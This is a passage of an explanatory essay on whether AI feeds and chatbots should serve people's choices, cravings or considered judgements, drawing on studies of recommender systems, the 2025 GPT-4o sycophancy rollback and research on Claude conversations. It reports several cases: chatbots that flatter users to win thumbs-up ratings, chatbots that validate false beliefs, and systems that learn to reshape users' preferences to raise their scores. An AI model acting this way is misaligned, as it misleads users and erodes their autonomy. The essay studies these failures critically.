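The platform could estimate p by surveying users and comparing their satisfaction after long and short visits. It could also insert a pause and see how many people leave at once, since someone who still wants to watch will carry on. It could count how many people open the app at all, because if sessions are long but the number of visitors is shrinking, the feed is probably keeping people who would rather leave. And if more people ask for breaks as engagement rises, as many did in the phone-use experiment when they could set limits, the extra engagement is probably unwelcome. All these methods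 use either what people say or choices they make when the next clip isn't immediately in front of them.

### What people click and what they are glad to have read

The most direct test of choice against valuation is an experiment on news recommendations. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one recommender on each kind of answer. Another 6,488 people then responded to 42 of the articles, and most received a recommendation from one of the two systems for an article they had not seen. The "actual" recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" one was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

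People could accept the recommended article or take a random one from a set of ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
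| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People's choices diverged from their valuations. They were more likely to choose the articles they felt drawn to, and enjoyed them more, but judged that the other articles had done them more good. They also said they would pay about 19% more for the "ideal" service.

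The experiment has limits as a test of the choice account. The "actual" recommender learned from what people said they wanted, not from their past clicks, so it may be closer to the desire account. Some participants may have reported feeling better off after the finance tips because that seemed the respectable answer. Enjoyment is presumably part of what makes reading worthwhile, so the results don't show that the "ideal" articles were better for people overall. Still, a system scored on clicks would have picked the recommender that people rated as less helpful.

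### What the audits of Twitter and X found

Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking algorithm kept people on the site longer than a feed of the newest posts did. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked whether people also said they wanted what the algorithm showed them. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

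Compared with tweets in the newest-first feed, the algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Users rated the picks slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political picks lower than political tweets in the newest-first feed, by 0.18. Their stated preferences therefore weakly agreed with the engagement-based selection for tweets in general but conflicted with it for political tweets. This is indirect evidence of a conflict within each person, because the audit compared people's ratings with what the algorithm selected for them, not with what they went on to click.

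Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and fewer of its tweets were hostile. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. This analysis was exploratory, and each feed drew on a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform with millions of posts could perhaps find civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a user had rated equally by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more from their own side.

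That result is a reason for caution about replacing clicks with quick ratings. Someone who answers "no" to every tweet from the other party has stated a preference, but might judge on reflection that it is better to hear from that party sometimes.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure of what people care about. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and gave them a questionnaire that ranks 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts on their feeds. They then calculated how well each person's ranking matched the values in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

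Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with their own, at −0.15 on average. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the result. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero for both parties and slightly negative for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm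 will show them more posts of that kind. The summary in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts showed the opposite.

The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, of which about 65 would have been replies, and they did not test whether replying causes the mismatch. But suppose they are right that it does. Maya sees a post mocking people who use food banks and replies to defend them, expressing values that the post conflicts with. She chose to reply and judged that she should, so her choice does not conflict with her valuation. X's algorithm went wrong by treating her reply as a request for more posts like that one.

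Interpreting choices better might fix this particular problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, as saying that X no longer favours replies in general. He said that giving much more weight to predicted replies when the post came from a friend had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. X would still be learning from what people do, but it would no longer treat every reply as meaning the same thing.

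A feed may also change the judgements developers would use to evaluate it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. If a survey then found that users approved of their feeds, the feeds themselves might have caused part of that approval.

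### Feeds built on something other than engagement

One alternative is to let people say which values they want to see. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's X feeds by the same 19 values. In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw their ordinary feed beside one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several recognised it about 62% of the time.

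These experiments show that a system can turn a stated value into a feed that people recognise. They don't show that anyone was better off with that feed, or even preferred it for daily use. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the new feeds and their order in X's feed, and took this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect what users want to see. That inference is weak because a random shuffle would have been just as uncorrelated, and because X had already selected the posts that the experiment re-ranked.

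In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, participants produced one with better sources than a feed built for engagement, and found it more satisfying. The researchers excluded people who already engaged with the kind of news they said they wanted, so the study doesn't show how common the gap is. Choosing for someone else removes the temptation, which may be why participants chose better sources. But they were judging what another person should read, and people can hold others to standards that they would not want a system to apply to them.

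Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago tested a feed that did not rely on users' values. Northwestern's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One feed maximised predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

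The engagement feed made no significant difference to how much participants posted, liked or shared, so there is little sign that their choices favoured it, and the experiment is not a clear case of people choosing what they don't value. It does show that a feed designed to maximise engagement can fail to increase several kinds of it, and that a calmer feed can be no less enjoyable. The calmer feed also reflected the researchers' view of what was wrong with the others, which users may not share.

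### Chatbots that learn from ratings

Developers can also train chatbots on what people pick. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and could validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

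The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose Ben asks about his plan to open a café, and the model can either praise the plan or point out a flaw.

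| Answer | Main reward | Expected user rating | Total, ratings at half weight | Total, ratings at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 10 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Praises the plan | 7 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

Giving more weight to ratings is enough to make praise the better-rewarded answer, even though neither signal changes between the last two columns. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

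OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it had released several changes together, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Its account also doesn't describe people acting against their judgement. When Ben gives the praise a thumbs-up, he probably does think it is the better answer, but he is mistaken because he doesn't know about the flaw. He would give the same answer if asked again, whereas Ana at midnight could say that she ought to stop. So sycophancy is a problem for any objective that takes people's immediate judgements at face value, including a version of the valuation account that leaves out informed reflection.

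Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in ratings of its chatbot, Claude. In their 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to look for signs of "disempowerment" in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. By this they meant that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a far-fetched theory, declare that a user's partner was manipulative, or write an emotional message that the user then sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300.

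In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was below average, however, when there were signs that the person had adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its advice, and some of these users wrote that they regretted what they had sent. Only some users leave ratings, and a classifier can't detect what happens after a conversation ends. But the reversal suggests that these people changed their judgement once they saw the consequences, which is stronger evidence about considered valuation than a thumbs-up alone.

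People can also prefer one kind of help when another would benefit them more. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, and let them request advice in one of eight styles modelled on how AI assistants might respond. Advice that explained the reasoning step by step improved accuracy the most, by about 22 percentage points, but participants ranked that style third.

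That style's third place means little, because the ranking did not reliably separate it from three others. Elsewhere in the paper, Sabouri and colleagues also credit the largest improvement to a different style, a plain statement of the key fact. Participants more clearly preferred a style that surrounded the fact with related context over all the others, although its improvement of about 10 points was not statistically reliable. Each style covered a different set of only five claims, so some of these differences may come from the claims rather than the styles.

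Even if the differences are real, they are between preference and accuracy, not between choice and valuation. The ranking was a judgement, which participants made after using all eight styles and learning after each claim whether they were right. Many praised advice that was short and quick, so some may have knowingly accepted a few more mistakes to save effort. Others may have ranked the styles wrongly because they didn't notice which one helped them most. A developer would need to know which explanation applies before overriding a participant's ranking, since only the second involves an error in the ranking.

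Asking people to rate an answer after they have seen its results would correct some ratings, as it did for the users who regretted their messages. Waiting helps less when people have come to believe something false. In the Anthropic study, people who appeared to have accepted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations more favourably than average, presumably because they continued to think Claude had told them the truth.

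## What have philosophers, researchers and developers proposed as the target?

Someone who distrusts clicks and quick ratings can look for better evidence of what people prefer, or give the system a different target. Most current proposals do some of both. They also face two difficulties however they define preference. A system that maximises needs a measure of how strong preferences are, and a capable system can change people's preferences as well as satisfy them.

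### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible aims for an AI system serving one person. Suppose Ana tells her assistant at midnight to keep playing clips.

| Target | What the system does | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it, taken literally | Plays clips until the battery dies |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Plays clips until she falls asleep |
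| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Finds more clips like the ones she finishes |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Perhaps stops, depending on what she doesn't know |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Helps her sleep |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Perhaps tells her the time and lets her decide |

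Gabriel raises three problems for revealed preferences. People prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future. They have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may come to want very little. A system that served such preferences could entrench the discrimination that produced them.

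Moving to desires or valuations solves only part of this. Ana's judgement is a better guide than her taps to how the clips affect her. But preferences about other people's lives remain a problem, as they were when Ali's friends wanted him to get the meal. Adaptation affects all three accounts. Suppose Leila's employer has passed her over for promotion for ten years. She no longer applies for the job or wants it, and she sincerely thinks she is better off where she is. She might change her mind on reflection if she learned that her employer had been discriminating, but she might not if her ambitions have shrunk for good.

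Gabriel doubts that informed preferences are enough. On Hume's view of reason, someone can know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to hurt themselves or others. A system that served people's interests would avoid that, and Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about what it is rational to want. But stealing can be in a person's interest, so Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of the targets. One such principle lets people direct the system as they wish unless this harms someone else.

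Gabriel acknowledges the obvious objection that we don't know which principles to use or who should choose them. He proposes looking for a fair way of choosing, so that people with different moral beliefs can endorse the result, rather than trying to find the true moral theory. This is a sensible way to set limits on what an assistant may do, but following a principle such as "do as the person wishes" within those limits still requires an account of what counts as a person's wishes.

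### Counting desires and judgements together

A pluralist could leave choices out of the target but keep both felt desires and judgements, since each seems to matter without the other. The dog waiting at the door has desires but no judgements. Philosophers have imagined "Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure, pain or attraction but still believe that some projects are worth pursuing, and it would seem wrong to wreck those projects for fun.

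Choices seem to matter less in themselves. A person with locked-in syndrome is awake but almost unable to move, so they can make very few choices, yet things can matter to them as much as to anyone. A defender of the choice account can appeal to what this person would choose if they could move, but those hypothetical choices seem to matter only because they would reflect what the person wants or thinks best. Heathwood's joyless chess player would seem to lose nothing if we stopped it, at least if it also believed that nothing mattered.

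The philosopher Luke Roelofs suggests that desires and judgements might belong together because in both, something appears to the creature as a reason to act. Ana's craving presents the next clip as worth having, and her judgement does the same for sleep.

The main objection is that this doesn't tell Ana's assistant what to do at midnight, when one appearance favours the clip and the other favours sleep. The assistant needs a way to weigh them against each other, and no obvious fact provides one. It could ask Ana how much her cravings should count, but her answer would be a judgement, so the assistant would be using the valuation account to set the weights.

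### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for any system with a broad role. They accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as a driver might trade time against tolls. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that other systems should meet the standards of their own roles. The people with a stake in each system would negotiate its standards.

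One argument for this is that preferences change with time and context, so a system that helps with everything has no single set of preferences to match. Another is that the data developers collect is often not about overall preference. Suppose Maya works as a rater and has to mark the more helpful of two answers. She marks a tidy list, though she preferred the other answer. She is applying one standard, helpfulness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers are wrong to treat such marks as preferences all things considered. If they are right, some chatbots already learn from judgements about norms, though developers call those judgements preferences.

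The proposal has practical appeal because people already know a good deal about how assistants should behave. If Ana asked a human assistant at lunch to remind her about bedtime, the assistant would know to remind her and not to lock her in her room, without first having to define preference. But a good assistant also tries to find out what their employer wants. When Ana says one thing at lunch and does another at midnight, the norms of the role may forbid some responses without settling which of her wishes the assistant should serve.

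Roles can also have bad norms, as the history of domestic service shows. Negotiation is meant to correct this, but the outcome depends on who takes part and how much power they have. Users of a free video app, for example, would have little power over its owner.

### Thick models of value

Another proposal keeps people's values as the target but changes how systems represent them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. A preference ordering leaves this out. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the ordering is the same whether they do so out of ambition or under pressure. Economists can try to correct the ordering by asking what the person would prefer with full information, but they then need some outside standard for what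 counts as full information.

Written principles can be too vague to determine what a chatbot should do. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, for example, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't determine whether the chatbot should give the answers, refuse or explain the ideas. Edelman and colleagues argue that, without more structure, the chatbot may interpret the same words differently each time.

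Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone might begin by saying that it should tell her not to, because of the Bible. If asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they might mention whether she can talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. The method records what people think is worth attending to, and filters out slogans and mere means to an end. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another in that situation would have become wiser. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph to find which values rank as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result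 were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This method still draws on preferences, because people who call one value wiser than another are judging it better. It is therefore a careful way of eliciting valuations. It could help Ana's assistant because, if she watches clips for company, calling her sister might serve her better than more clips or an early night.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a value. A participant who believes that scripture settles the question might feel that the interview had replaced their conviction with a milder one. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the proposal describes what good representations would look like but not how to train or control a system that uses them.

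### How strong is a preference?

To maximise the satisfaction of preferences, a system usually needs a measure of their strength as well as their order. When outcomes are uncertain, it must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. If it serves several people, it must weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Each of the three accounts suggests a way to measure strength.

On the choice account, we can use gambles to measure how strongly someone prefers an option. Suppose Ben and his flatmate Leo can have a party, a film or a quiet night on Saturday. Ben likes the party best and the quiet night least, and he is indifferent between the film for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the party and a 40% chance of the quiet night. If we score the party 1 and the quiet night 0, the film scores 0.6 for him. Leo ranks the options in the reverse order, and a similar test gives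 the film a score of 0.3 for him.

| Evening | Ben | Leo | Total | Total with Ben's scores doubled | Total with Leo's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Film | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Quiet night | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ben's choices between gambles show how he trades one evening off against another. But if u represents his preferences over gambles, so does a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. Doubling his scores therefore changes which evening has the highest total without changing any of the choices we would expect from him. So we cannot work out which total to use from the choices that Ben and Leo each make for themselves.

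We could require everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. That assumes the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which will be wrong if Leo has a migraine and Ben is only mildly in the mood for a party. It also makes the result depend on which other options are listed. Suppose we add the option of having a plumber take up the floor. Leo finds this exactly as bad as the party, and for Ben it is as far below the quiet night as the quiet night is below the party. Ben's scores become 1 for the party, 0.8 for the film, 0.5 for the quiet night and 0 for the plumber. The party and the quiet night used to tie, but the quiet night now beats the party by 1.5 to 1 because of an option that neither Leo nor Ben wants.

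On the desire account, we could measure a desire's strength by how strongly its object pulls a person's attention and how hard it is to look away. This works fairly well for comparing one person's desires. A craving that interrupts Ana's work ten times an hour is probably stronger than one that interrupts it once. But attention is limited, and this method measures only the share a desire takes up. A mild itch can occupy someone who has nothing else to think about. If Ben can think only about the party and Leo only about silence, each desire takes up all of one person's attention, and we still don't know whether the two are equally strong.

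On the valuation account, we can ask people to rate options on a scale. Even one person's ratings may be rough. The philosopher Tim Schroeder points out that he knows he prefers securing his father's health to doing the laundry, but perhaps can't tell by introspection how much more. And an 8 from Ben may not mean the same as an 8 from Leo.

A 2019 survey in Ghana and Kenya by the research organisation IDinsight shows how large the differences could be. It asked people to choose between saving a child's life in their community and giving the community cash. About 38% chose the life even when the alternative was $10 million, the largest sum on offer. Among those who switched to the cash at a lower sum, 54% preferred it at less than $30,000. If a dollar to the community has the same value for everyone, some people value the child's life more than 300 times as much as others do. But the answers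 are also consistent with the child's life having the same value for everyone, in which case those people value the dollar less than a three-hundredth as much as the others do.

We might ask people whether they would rather be in Ben's position or Leo's. The philosopher Jacob Barrett describes a political activist in jail who would rather be at a fancy resort. But she despises the corrupt politician staying there so much that she would rather be herself in jail than be him. Her answer mainly reflects what she thinks of him, and is very little evidence of which of them is better off.

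Comparisons between people therefore need a further assumption, such as giving each person's range of outcomes equal weight. Choosing that assumption is a decision about fairness, which we could not settle by collecting more data about Ben and Leo. An assistant that works only for Ana can often avoid this decision.

### Changing the preference instead of satisfying it

Ana's assistant still has a problem if her preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can influence the preferences they are scored on. In its simplest example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this change beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

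In a similar example, Ana's feed can show her either ordinary clips or clips designed to outrage her. A night of ordinary clips leaves her calm the next day, and a night of outrage clips leaves her hooked on them. The table shows how she scores each kind of night in each state.

| Type of night | Calm Ana | Hooked Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 2 | 0 |
| Outrage clips | −10 | 6 |

Ana starts out calm. If the feed shows her ordinary clips for H nights, its total score is 2H. If it shows her outrage every night, it loses 10 on the first night and gains 6 on each of the others, for a total of

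−10 + 6(H − 1) = 6H − 16

This is more than 2H whenever H is greater than 4. Over 30 nights, outrage scores 164 and ordinary clips score 60. The feed only has to learn that showing outrage early leads to higher scores later, which doesn't require a theory of Ana's mind or a plan to change her.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a class of settings with two possible states and no way back from the second. If the changed person gives high enough scores on average in the long run, a system that adds up the scores people give as they go along will change the person, provided it looks far enough ahead.

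The feed in the example uses Ana's preferences as they are each night. Its designers could use her preferences from a single time instead.

| Whose scores count over 30 nights | Ordinary clips | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is each night | 60 | 164 |
| Ana as she is on the first night | 60 | −300 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 60 | 180 |

Using her scores from the first night protects her here, but only because she started out calm. If she had started out hooked, the feed would keep her hooked, even if she would have been glad to lose the habit. This rule also doesn't always stop a system from changing people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scored everything by his original ambition would push him into becoming a poet and keep him there.

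Using her scores from the end favours outrage even if there is only one night, because the feed has already changed her when she gives her score. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this rule. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can score well by persuading or flattering them.

A shorter horizon helps prevent some kinds of influence. A feed optimized over only three nights would have no incentive to hook Ana. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and damages trust later, so a short horizon makes that problem worse.

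Using a considered valuation amounts to picking one version of the person and scoring everything by that version's judgments. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the choice is a good one, but we cannot work out which version to pick from the scores alone. Suppose we replace the outrage clips with piano practice, and Ana finds the first evening miserable but comes to love it. The scores are the same as before, yet many of us would now be happy for the assistant to encourage her, especially if she had asked it to.

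Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that lets a system influence someone only if every version of the person that the system could lead to would rate the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out the outrage, but also the piano, because calm Ana scores both at −10. When the versions disagree this much, the system may have to do nothing.

### Which kind of preference is easiest to shift?

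Choices are probably the easiest to shift. The comparison site changed which insurance Ben picked by sorting the plans differently, which worked immediately and didn't require any lasting change in him. Desires seem to take longer. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people became sadder over several weeks about parting from their chatbots.

Judgements have some protection that choices and cravings lack, because people can ask for reasons and compare a new conclusion with what they have long believed. But X's algorithmic feed changed users' political opinions within seven weeks, and a change of wording can affect what people say they think best as easily as it affects what they choose. None of these experiments measured changes in choices, cravings and judgements on a common scale, so the ranking is tentative.

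What the person can still notice afterwards also matters. If a website's layout leads Ben to pick the wrong plan, he may later see that he wanted the other one. If the feed strengthens Ana's craving, she can still say that she would be better off without it. But if the feed changes her judgement, she may no longer see anything wrong. Valuations may be harder for a system to manipulate than choices, but when a system aimed at valuations does manipulate them, the manipulation will be harder to detect.

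### Endorsement by the later self

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. The system would try to improve a person's well-being, but could use only policies that meet certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement. At a chosen time T, the person looks back on everything that has happened, τ, with the preferences they have by then, θ_T. Their dissatisfaction must stay below a set tolerance:

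D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. This measure is attractive because people often see the benefits or drawbacks of something only afterwards. Some Claude users regretted messages they had sent on its advice, and a system required to keep dissatisfaction low would have a reason to avoid giving such advice.

But the person looking back may have been shaped to approve. On the last of her 30 nights of outrage, hooked Ana thinks they were well spent, so the constraint would allow them, even though calm Ana would have been horrified.

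Kanwal and Tran's other constraints help to different degrees. One limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. It would allow a system to help Ana put the phone down, but because it concerns only the amount of conflict, it would also be met if she stopped caring about sleep. Another forbids the system from worsening the factual errors behind a person's preferences. That would exclude outrage clips that misled Ana, but perhaps not accurate clips chosen to make her angry. A further constraint requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

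The best protection is a limit on influence. The system compares the person's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, and both the gap at any moment and the total gap over time must stay below a cap. If we count calm as 0 and hooked as 1, and the baseline keeps Ana calm, the outrage feed puts her 1 unit from the baseline on each of the 29 nights after the first. A cap of 5 on the total would therefore rule out the feed, whether or not she later approved of it.

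The same cap would rule out the piano if the baseline assumed that Ana never played. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline depend on the setting, so an AI tutor might have to keep its effects close to those of a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard when someone is already becoming addicted. They do not specify the baseline, the caps or the measure of distance, so a developer must choose them and, in doing so, decide which changes in a person are improvements, much as with a considered valuation.

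### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The rules that leading developers publish for their chatbots mention nearly all these targets, and rank or balance them instead of maximising one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists five things that Claude should attend to when it helps someone: their immediate desires, their final goals, unstated standards that a response should meet, their autonomy and their well-being. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices, because the person probably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. If it disagrees with the fix the person wants, it can object but should then try to do it their way.

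OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that it now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and requires the model to understand what people intend and value instead of just following their words. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

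Both companies also refer to what people would endorse on reflection. Anthropic uses this idea to decide which kinds of reliance on Claude are acceptable. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve may not be. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's model should check with a person when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection.

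Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she wants to sleep by eleven, then asks it at midnight for another chapter of a story. Under either document, the chatbot should probably remind her of what she said and then write the chapter if she still wants it. Anthropic's reason would be to balance her well-being against her right to decide, and OpenAI's would be that her earlier remark is evidence of what she intends. The documents give less guidance if she says yes every night and regrets it the next morning. thezvi makes a related complaint that many of the new examples in the Model Spec don't show what to do when principles conflict, because several principles already support the same answer.

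The companies also try to prevent some of the failures seen in feeds and ratings. Anthropic tells Claude not to be sycophantic, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI lets users ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae reports that the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. But OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution.
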